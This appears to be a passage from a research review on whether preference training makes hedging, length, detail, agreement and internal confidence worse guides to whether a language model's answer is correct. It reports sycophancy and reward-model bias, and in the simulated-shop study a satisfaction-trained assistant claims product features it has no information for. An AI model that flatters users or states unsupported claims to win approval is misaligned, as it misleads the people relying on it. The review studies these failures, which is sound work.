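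This depends on collecting new ratings. A reward model trained on older, rougher answers may keep rewarding polish, and other cues, such as length, may still increase. Still, accuracy can improve alongside approval. It did when InstructGPT worked from a supplied text, which a rater can compare with the answer.

### Does truth have no influence on the reward?

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that RLHF makes models indifferent to truth. The argument draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished lying from "bullshit", or speech produced without concern for whether it is true. According to DeVilling, raters favour helpful, comprehensive and polished answers and mark down those that admit uncertainty. The resulting preference signals capture fluency, helpfulness and tone, "none of which encode truth", so "truth carries no gradient". This means that making an answer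 truer does not raise its reward.

This is true of answers that raters can't tell apart, though not in general. If raters don't notice that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, not 1871, both dates earn the same reward. But even the hurried evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming task approved correct programs more often than incorrect ones.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the language model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave agreement the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts, and generally scored correction higher on the rest. When the researchers generated many replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had the higher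 average score and less common on the others. Corrections may sometimes score well for reasons other than truth, such as explaining more, but a reward unrelated to truth would be unlikely to score them higher so often.

DeVilling's examples don't establish the stronger claim either. In one, a model without access to a clock states the exact time in Tokyo, then apologizes when the user objects. In another, a model writes code for a software library that doesn't exist. These examples show that trained models fabricate, but DeVilling doesn't compare them with the same models before preference training, which may have fabricated just as much. A rater could also catch both errors without special expertise. DeVilling's proposed remedy, training raters to penalize unjustified claims, assumes that preference data can carry information about truth after all.

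Truth probably affects the reward only as far as raters can detect it. Its effect should be strong for a short sum, weaker for a plausible program that a rater tests twice, and close to zero for an obscure date that nobody looks up. When nobody checks an answer, polish can still raise the reward even if the answer is wrong, while correctness does not raise it.

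## Does the training reward favour confidence, length and detail?

Reward models usually give hedged answers lower scores, and many favour lists, jargon and agreement with the user. Some older ones also favour long answers, while several newer ones give them lower scores. Researchers find these biases by looking for patterns in the answers that raters chose, or by comparing a reward model's scores for two versions of the same answer. These tests show which way training pushes an answer's wording. They can't show that a cue no longer helps people spot wrong answers, because that depends on how training changes right and wrong answers in the finished model.

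### From human choices to a reward score

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) traced hedging and emphasis from human choices to a reward model and then to finished chatbots. (A different team tested people on anagrams and sums.) They used models from 2023, so their figures are out of date.

They used a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant to score responses to questions about capital cities. The responses were plain ("It's"), emphatic ("I'm 100% certain it's") or hedged ("I'm not sure, maybe it's"). They also counted emphatic and hedging phrases in the preference datasets behind that reward model, and showed 25 people the beginnings of such responses, asking whether they would rely on the answer or look it up.

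| Wording | Average reward score | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | – | – | about 90% |
| Emphatic | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% | about 90% |
| Hedged | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% | about 10% |

The raters liked plain wording best and hedged wording least. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones, and they chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. The reward model ranked the three kinds of wording in the same order, but with much larger gaps. It scored plain wording 5.89 points above hedged wording, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means a 99.7% chance of winning a comparison. The gaps may be larger partly because the reward model scored short responses that differed in little besides the wording, while people compared whole texts.

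A reward for plain wording is still a reward for sounding sure, because people relied on plain statements as readily as on emphatic ones.

The finished models are consistent with a reward that favours confidence. The original GPT-3 and a version with supervised fine-tuning hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases, while a version with RLHF used emphatic phrases more often. The LLaMA 2 models changed in the same direction. Still, when Zhou and colleagues asked nine models exam questions, mostly with instructions to express certainty or explain their reasoning, 53% of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. They don't report the same comparison for the models before preference training, so we can't tell from these figures whether the gap had narrowed.

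Misplaced confidence can also keep harming people's decisions after it stops. In a 50-round trivia game, players decided whether to rely on an imaginary AI agent and learned after each round whether they had decided well. When the agent sounded sure only of right answers, players made the right decision 97% of the time. In a second version, the agent sounded sure of five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Players made the right decision in 76% of those rounds and only 86% of the later ones, even though the agent's wording was reliable again. In a third version, the agent instead hedged on five right answers, and players recovered fully, from 66% to 98%. Each version had only 25 players, but the result suggests that a reward against hedging pushes models towards overconfidence, the more harmful of the two mistakes.

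### Hedging in newer reward models

A penalty on hedging would do little harm if it applied only to right answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using the OpenAssistant model and four newer reward models. They took right and wrong answers to questions in maths, common sense and general knowledge, and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of them. Ideally, a direct right answer would score highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a direct wrong answer.

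All five reward models significantly favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, the rate at which they scored it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. A model trained on these scores could therefore score higher by stating its mistakes more firmly.

Fein and colleagues corrected the scores without retraining the reward models. A reward model turns each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and computes the score from that. The researchers took answers that differed only in the hedge, averaged the internal states of the hedged and the direct versions, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a direction, p, that represents hedging. For each new answer, they removed the part of the internal state, h, that lies along this direction:

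h′ = h − α(p·h)p

With α = 1, they remove that part entirely, and the final score can no longer depend on it.

The correction reduced the penalty in all five models. The reward models still favoured direct wording on questions where they ranked the unhedged answers correctly, but now favoured hedged wording where they ranked those answers wrongly. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

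Removing too much can destroy useful information, though. In another test, the researchers attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to answers and checked whether the label a reward model scored highest matched that model's accuracy. With the correction set to α = 1, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, which did best with a weaker correction. Fein and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the scores corrected for hedging, so their results don't show whether it would hedge in the right places. Other researchers have tried to reward calibrated wording directly during training.

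A penalty on hedging doesn't by itself determine whether hedging still helps people spot wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right, and hedges in 20% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If a penalty divides the odds of hedging by 10 for every answer, the model hedges in about 2% of right answers and 13% of wrong ones.

| | Before training | Same penalty everywhere | Penalty on right answers only |
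|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers that hedge | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong answers that hedge | 60% | 13% | 60% |
| Chance that a hedged answer is right | 44% | 30% | 9% |
| Chance that an unhedged answer is right | 82% | 72% | 85% |
| Correlation of unhedged wording with correctness | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.66 |

If training penalizes hedging equally in right and wrong answers, a hedge becomes a stronger warning, but most wrong answers no longer contain one. If it penalizes hedging only in right answers, wording becomes a much better guide to correctness. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalized hedging in both right and wrong answers. This makes it more likely that wording becomes a less reliable guide, but only a test of the trained model's answers could confirm it.

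### Length and style-adjusted leaderboards

The PRISM ratings rose with length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar finding by Prasann Singhal and colleagues, that the length of answers correlated with people's choices in preference datasets.

Developers know that reward models can learn to prefer longer answers, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school maths problems, where a solution can be longer without being less correct. Each problem had a wrong solution (184 words on average), a right one of similar length (171 words) and a wordy version of the right one (477 words). When the lengths were similar, the OpenAssistant model did no better than chance. It picked the right solution much more often when it was wordy, so the model was responding to length rather than to the mathematics. Several newer models,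 whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, did worse when the right solution was wordy. They sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long right one.

This reversal doesn't hold for every kind of task. Across the varied tasks of RewardBench2, one of the newer models still tended to score longer answers higher (a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the OpenAssistant model). That may be reasonable, since longer answers are sometimes better.

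The correction that worked for hedging also worked for length, reducing the OpenAssistant model's correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. In a test closer to real use, the researchers generated 64 solutions to each maths problem and kept the one with the highest score. The correction raised the average accuracy of the chosen solutions only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so the bias had lowered accuracy only slightly there.

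Some leaderboards, which rank chatbots by how often their answers win comparisons, now also adjust for style. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, introduced a ranking in 2024 meant to separate style from substance. AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, reports a win rate adjusted for length.

One way to adjust a chatbot ranking for style is to add a term for it, such as answer length, to the Bradley–Terry formula. The log-odds that one chatbot beats another then equal the difference in their strength plus a weight times the difference in their answers' length. Suppose a chatbot wins 60% of its votes against a rival, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If its longer answers account for all of that 0.41, the adjusted ranking rates the two chatbots as equally strong.

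Adjusting a ranking for answer length gives developers less reason to pad their answers. But the adjusted ranking estimates how people would vote if answers were equally long, not which answers are true. It can also remove credit a chatbot earned by including more useful information.

### Lists, jargon and vague claims

Reward models can exaggerate people's preferences, and sometimes they favour features that people dislike. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. The model then rewrote each exaggerated answer to remove the exaggeration, so that both versions were rewrites and differed mainly in that feature. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgements per pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models.

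On average, the amount of a feature in a response correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with a strong reward model's scores (+0.36). The reward models' choices differed from the majority's on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists, because people liked lists too.

The training data help explain this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train the reward models, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. The reward models seem to have turned the slight preference for jargon into a strong one, although people mostly rejected jargon when the answers differed in little else.

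The result for vagueness matters most to someone looking for errors. One vague answer in the study says that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", while the specific version says that exercise reduces visceral fat and thereby lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. A reader can look up the specific claims, but the vague ones are hard to prove wrong. Rewarding vagueness may therefore remove the detail readers need to check an answer, even while it increases the number of claims.

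Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the exaggerated version was marked as worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. For lists, where the models had already matched people's preferences, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The study compares the models with people's preferences throughout, so it doesn't show which version of an answer was more accurate.

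### Agreement with the user

Readers can also see at a glance whether an answer agrees with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the origin of sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of answers from a preference dataset collected by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

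But agreeing with users is often right, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to judge how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less. Many pairs were tied.

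| User's claim | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is weak overall and often strongest where agreement is justified. The large figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is an exception. Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries, shows a slight preference against agreement, so how developers collect ratings affects what they reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note that a model could learn to associate agreement in general with reward, even from data in which most of the agreement was deserved.

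Reward models seem to have learned to favour answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favoured the user's wrong suggestion on between 24% and 63% of these questions. The correction that worked for hedging and length didn't work here, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks.

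Shapira and colleagues derive a more selective remedy, a penalty on agreement with false beliefs that is just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. To apply it, a developer needs to know which of the user's beliefs are false, which is hardest where raters can't check the answer either. Shapira and colleagues also found more sycophancy in a model trained with PPO than in its supervised version, as you would expect if the reward favours agreement.

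Human approval can't be the whole reason models give up a right answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B." In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found that the parts of the network behind this behaviour already existed before any assistant training. They also tested six models in plain text, without the usual chat format, and found that assistant training had made four of them less likely to follow the hint and one more likely.

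Gupta and colleagues also compared models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, and found that the hint's influence grew in 12 of 13 tests. The reward at that stage came from automatic checks of correctness, not from human preferences. An increase in agreement after training therefore does not prove that raters rewarded agreement.

### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models instead of human raters to provide rewards and compare finished models, but surface cues influence language models too. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, the models chose the more sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, while people did so about half the time.

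A judge's instructions can also increase inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps on scores from an AI judge whose grading rules either emphasized or played down a value such as empathy or supportiveness. Emphasizing the value raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with playing it down. The effect is modest, and the researchers chose these values because they were likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

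In *Represented but misread*, the lens-model study of AI judges, Jochen Laubrock had models judge which of 1,600 Chicago hotel reviews were truthful. Real guests wrote half of the reviews, and people paid to invent a stay wrote the other half. Laubrock measured 15 cues in each review and compared how well each cue predicted truthfulness with how models from four families used it.

After post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, all these models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, though length and detail barely correlated with truthfulness (r = 0.03). The models ignored the strongest single cue, words such as "I" and "my", which were more common in the invented reviews (r = −0.33). Yet simple classifiers could separate real reviews from invented ones well using the models' internal states, so those states contained information that the models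 didn't use in their answers.

Post-training didn't make every model a worse judge of reviews. The match between a model's use of the cues and their validity (G in the lens model equation) fell from 0.83 to 0.26 in one Gemma model but rose from 0.17 to 0.53 in a Qwen model. Length wasn't linked to truth in these reviews, but people wrote them, so that finding doesn't carry over to chatbot answers.

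Post-training helped much more with negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The table shows how well the models told true negated statements from false ones, measured by sensitivity (d′), which had a maximum possible value of 4.54.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
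| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The untrained Apertus model mostly ranked the false statements as more likely to be true. The starting figures for the two Gemma models are less reliable because those models seldom used the requested answer words. Laubrock tested Apertus and OLMo 2 at each stage of training and found that the improvement came during supervised fine-tuning, so preference training did not cause it.

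Correctly labelled examples can also teach a judge cues that fail on other kinds of text. Laubrock trained OLMo 2 on about 2,000 correct judgements of whether a person or an AI had written a news article. On newspaper texts from a different source, the model's sensitivity was 2.18, compared with −0.06 after the same training without these examples. On short chat messages, adding the examples lowered sensitivity from 0.04 to −0.58, which is worse than guessing, because the features that identified AI-written news didn't distinguish AI-written chat in the same way.

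## Do surface cues track correctness less well after preference training?

In one experiment, surface cues clearly tracked correctness less well after preference training. Researchers trained a simulated shop assistant to please customers who couldn't check its answers, and its claims about products became a much less reliable guide to the facts. The other evidence is mixed. Training often makes a model's internal probabilities too high, yet they sometimes separate right answers from wrong ones better than before. In models trained to reason at length, long reasoning has become a sign of error. Researchers don't seem to have measured how well detail or polished style predicts correctness before and after preference training.

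### The simulated shop

In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an assistant helps a customer choose between three products, such as televisions. The customer sees only the prices, while the assistant also has a list of features, sometimes with gaps. The customer asks which products have a particular feature and must rely on the assistant's reply.

Liang and colleagues made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no entry for it in the assistant's list. They tested two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded the models for customers' immediate satisfaction. Another language model classified what each reply claimed about the feature. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8b, with the figure before training to the left of each arrow.

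| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature | Left it uncertain | Denied the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| No information | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

After training, the model usually claimed the feature regardless of what its list contained. Liang and colleagues measured the association between the list and the claims with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other. The association fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after training.

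In one scenario, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. Before training, Llama-2-7b replied that the list didn't specify the screen type of two televisions, and that the third wasn't OLED. After training, it replied that the first two could offer "superior picture quality with deeper blacks", which is what people buy OLED screens for.

The table also shows that a model's claim that a product had the feature was weaker evidence after training. Before training, Llama-3-8b claimed the feature 7.4 times as often when the product had it as when it didn't (87.5% against 11.8%). After training, this likelihood ratio was 1.4 (97.8% against 67.9%). If half of the products had the feature, these claims would be correct 88% of the time before training and 59% afterwards. For Llama-2-7b, the likelihood ratio fell from 4.1 to 1.3.

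After preference training, a denial from Llama-3-8b was still strong evidence that the product lacked the feature. Before training, the model denied the feature about 17 times as often when the product lacked it as when the product had it. After training, the ratio was about 21, though that figure is rough because false denials were so rare. But the model denied only 26% of missing features after training, down from 62%.

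The study also covers wording, which is a surface cue like length, whereas a claim about a product is part of an answer's content. Before training, customers made slightly worse decisions after replies with vague qualifiers such as "may" or "in some cases" (a drop of 0.15 in a decision-quality score, with three other misleading habits held constant). After training, such qualifiers made no significant difference, so vagueness was no longer even a weak warning sign. The drop associated with true but misleading statements grew from 0.49 to 0.89 over the same training.

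### Did the model lose track of the facts?

The model still seemed to register the facts internally. Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and recorded the probability it assigned to the feature being present. They then calculated what they call the Bullshit Index, a measure of indifference to truth in Frankfurt's sense:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's internal probability and its claims. The index is 0 if the claims follow the probability exactly and 1 if the two are unrelated. It is also 0 if the model always claims the opposite of what it rates as likely, since that would be lying rather than indifference.

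Training raised the index by 0.285 (95% interval, 0.216 to 0.355). Part of this rise may be a ceiling effect, because claims that are nearly always positive leave little room for a strong correlation. Still, Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the truth rather than confused about it.

### Why the shop is a harsh test

This setting is especially unfavourable for preference training because customers can't look anything up, and they rate the assistant before they find out whether the product has the feature. The researchers also focused on the cheapest product, because good news about it pleases the customer most. A false "yes" therefore earns about as much reward as a true one. InstructGPT's labelers, by contrast, could check some answers against a supplied text.

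The starting models already replied like polite chatbots, so the experiment probably tested the effect of adding satisfaction training to ordinary assistant training. Liang and colleagues found that empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, misleading truths and unverified claims increased by 27% to 58% in the shop, but by only about 4% to 10% on two other sets of prompts.

Real training data contain questions that resemble the shop, such as one about an obscure date that no rater looks up. The experiment shows what can happen to answers to such questions when they dominate training, but it can't show how common they are in ordinary preference training.

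### Confidence that readers never see

A model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns internally to its answer or the certainty its wording expresses. Readers see only the wording, and in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, models' explanations conveyed little of the internal probabilities. Readers may therefore not notice a change in those probabilities.

Concern about the internal kind goes back at least to 2023, when OpenAI published its GPT-4 technical report. Before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched how often those answers were right, but the match was clearly worse afterward.

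*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a base model, which has learned only to predict text, tends to be calibrated because miscalibration makes its predictions worse. If it were 70% confident in answers that were right 60% of the time, it would predict better with lower confidence, so training would push its confidence down. Training for reward doesn't apply this pressure.

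They tested the idea by asking models the same question many times, grouping the answers by meaning, and treating the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but versions trained to follow instructions were not. Base models that reasoned step by step before answering weren't either, so models can be poorly calibrated without preference training.

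*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss. The researchers asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions, then counted the wrong answers that a model had given an average probability of at least 95%. The base models each gave 38 to 104 such answers, and the post-trained versions gave 10 to 35 times as many. Calibration error rose in every pair, in one case from 0.017 to 0.264.

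The published counts also show what readers could have learned from the 95% threshold if they had seen the probabilities. The next table gives the figures for the base model and its post-trained version.

| Model | Right when at least 95% sure | Right when less sure | Likelihood ratio | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% → 75% | 47% → 31% | 22 → 4.2 | 0.31 → 0.39 |
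| Qwen3-8B | 97% → 74% | 41% → 22% | 44 → 4.7 | 0.32 → 0.50 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 97% → 89% | 52% → 31% | 30 → 10 | 0.22 → 0.51 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 97% → 89% | 54% → 34% | 22 → 9.4 | 0.23 → 0.47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% → 77% | 44% → 22% | 25 → 4.2 | 0.35 → 0.54 |

After post-training, high confidence was a much weaker guarantee of a right answer, and the likelihood ratio fell in all five pairs. But the correlation between passing the threshold and being right rose in all five, because the base models were so rarely 95% sure that the threshold missed most of their right answers. The base version of Qwen3-8B passed it on only 18% of its right answers, compared with 61% for the post-trained version. A surge in confident errors therefore can't, by itself, show that the probabilities became less informative. But the higher correlation doesn't show that post-training made them better at separating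 right from wrong, because 95% may have been too strict a threshold for the base models.

Huang and colleagues also measured how much a model's answers varied in meaning when they asked the same question repeatedly, and the result is more worrying. This variation separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.78 in base models but 0.51, barely better than guessing, in post-trained models. However, they concentrated the repeated sampling on confident errors, so the figure may exaggerate the loss on ordinary questions.

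Part of the increase in confident errors came from the chat format in which people normally use these models. When Huang and colleagues gave post-trained and base models the same bare prompts, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. These comparisons can't separate the effects of preference training from those of supervised fine-tuning. The researchers also followed one Llama model through each stage and found that supervised fine-tuning narrowed the range of likely answers, while preference training widened the gap between the top answer and the alternatives.

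### Comparing the stages of training

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO by using each to further train the same small Qwen3 model on the same data. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. On the other tasks, it was the probability that the model would reply "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The results are averages over seven tasks.

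| | Accuracy | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly made confidence most reliable. Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made it less reliable, but their figures only weakly support this. Calibration error fell under both methods, which they attribute to higher accuracy rather than better confidence. GRPO barely changed the AUC. DPO lowered it slightly, almost entirely because of school maths problems, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629. On the other six tasks, the average AUC stayed at 0.81.

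The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so it may have lost some calibration before the experiment. The tasks also had known answers, and the training didn't depend on human preferences.

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect of training depended on when the researchers measured confidence. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and calculated confidence from how strongly the model favoured its most likely next words. Just before the original model started to reason, its confidence separated problems it would solve from those it wouldn't with an average AUC of 0.594. Reinforcement learning on checked answers lowered this to 0.320. An AUC below 0.5 means the model tended to be more confident about the problems it would get wrong.

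Once the reasoning was complete, the same model's confidence was the most useful for finding correct answers. Li and colleagues sampled many of its solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, which was right 57.4% of the time. When they counted only the most confident tenth of the solutions, accuracy rose to 62.8%. The same selection barely raised the original model's accuracy (46.2% to 46.4%) and lowered the supervised fine-tuned model's (59.8% to 54.4%). These results conflict with a simple rule that supervised training preserves useful confidence and reinforcement learning destroys it.

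### Doubts that readers can see

Internal probabilities help readers only if something in the text reflects them. A direct way to make a model's doubts visible is to ask it to check its own answer. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solve school maths problems, then check each answer and mark it as a pass or a fail. They tested the model before and after DPO. One version was trained to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, and another to prefer accurate checks to inaccurate ones.

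| | Before DPO | Trained on solutions | Trained on checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 83.1% | 86.6% | 83.6% |
| Wrong answers marked as fails | 67.8% | 44.7% | 46.3% |
| Right answers marked as fails | 13.4% | 10.2% | 4.3% |
| Chance that a fail mark is correct | 51% | 40% | 68% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Both versions caught far fewer of their own errors than the original model, but they also raised fewer false alarms. Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that preference optimization makes a model more confident in its outputs. The version trained on checks could still tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before. It only accepted answers more readily, so its warnings were more likely to be correct. The version trained on solutions seems to have also become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

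That loss could be chance, because each version made fewer than 60 errors in the test. Training on solutions also improved accuracy, so the loss may partly reflect which errors remained. The preference pairs recorded which solution or check was correct, so raters' dislike of hedging can't explain the missing warnings.

Models can also state their confidence, as a number or in a phrase such as "highly likely". *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with earlier models from the same Qwen2.5 family. In five of the six, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the earlier models, averaged over ten datasets. Most of the reasoning models had learned from examples of good reasoning or from checked answers, not from human preferences.

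Ordinary hedging did not improve in the same way. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label 15,282 responses from 15 models, some of them reasoning models. Reasoning models expressed doubt in 25–85% of responses, depending on the test, and comparison models in 4–28%. Among text-only models, responses that expressed doubt were right 13.9 percentage points less often than those that didn't.

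Responses may express doubt more often on hard questions, so the researchers also generated eight responses to each of 250 maths problems and compared responses to the same problem. In the ordinary version of a small Qwen3 model, responses that expressed doubt were right 9.4 percentage points less often than those that didn't. In the reasoning version, where doubt had become common, they were right about as often (+0.6 points).

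Hedging words may not reflect a model's internal doubts. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, looked for words in seven models' reasoning that were associated with a high internal probability for the final answer. These included "maybe" and "perhaps", which most readers would take as signs of doubt. Phrases about checking for a mistake were associated with lower probabilities.

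Both studies include the model's working, where "maybe" can be part of trying out an idea. There seem to be no figures comparing hedging in the same chatbot's final answers before and after preference training.

### Length

Most of the evidence on length also concerns reasoning models, and researchers usually measure the working, which some chatbots hide or summarize. In these models, long working is often a sign that the answer is wrong. On four tests in *U-Space* (2026), the median length for wrong answers was between 1.33 and 4.79 times that for right ones. The lengths for right and wrong answers overlapped a great deal, so length is a poor guide to whether a single answer is right.

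Training seems to have made length a better cue to correctness. Devic and colleagues found that the length of the working predicted correctness much better in reasoning models (AUC 0.62–0.79) than in the models they started from (0.56–0.60). *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found only a slight difference in length between right and wrong answers in base maths models, but a clearer one after training on another model's reasoning or with reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) compared answers to the same question and found no stable link between length and accuracy in general-purpose models, but in reasoning models shorter answers were more likely to be right.

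Length is a stronger cue for some models than for others. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's solutions to a set of maths problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3% of the time in its best group, which contained medium-length solutions, but only 44.4% of the time in its longest. One of the Qwen3 reasoning models was right 84.4% of the time in its longest group, only a few points below its best.

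*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that wrong answers grew longer during GRPO training of a small Qwen model, while right ones stayed about the same length. This difference made length a cue to correctness. The paper attributes the difference to the algorithm, which divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so a longer wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per word. The same pattern could appear if training fixed the easy, short errors and left the hard, long ones. Devic and colleagues found that length still predicted correctness after they accounted for both the algorithm's bias and the difficulty of the problem.

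Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes that models need reasoning training for response length to indicate correctness. Althoubi tested eight models, including two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. On open-ended maths problems, response length separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well with long reasoning (average AUC 0.872) and without it (0.878). The highest AUC came from a Gemma model with no reasoning training.

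According to Althoubi, the type of question explains the disagreement. Devic and colleagues relied largely on multiple-choice and knowledge questions, where answer length varies little. On open-ended maths problems, harder questions lead to longer answers. Length may also explain why some hedging predicts correctness. In one model, the number of words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.807, but the AUC fell to 0.474 after Althoubi adjusted for length.

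These findings complicate the idea that training removes useful cues. In several models, length became more informative, but longer working was a sign of a wrong answer, the opposite of what readers expect. Someone who trusted longer working more, as Steyvers and colleagues' participants trusted longer explanations more, would put the most trust in the answers most likely to be wrong. In lens-model terms, R_e could rise while G became negative.

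Human approval didn't produce this pattern, though, because most of the training used checked answers or examples of reasoning. Preference training makes ordinary chatbot answers longer, but researchers don't seem to have tested whether it changes how well their length predicts correctness.

### Style and detail

Post-training makes a model's writing easier to recognize as AI-written. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same openings of news articles, essays, stories and other texts written by people, and kept only continuations within 20% of the original's length. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 9.2% of the base models' continuations and 98.5% of the post-trained models'. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 2.9% and 84.5%.

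This could be a ceiling effect. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a model's choice of first word became steadily more predictable during reinforcement learning. But neither study recorded whether the text was correct. The base models' more varied style may never have been related to accuracy, in which case readers lost no useful cue when it disappeared.

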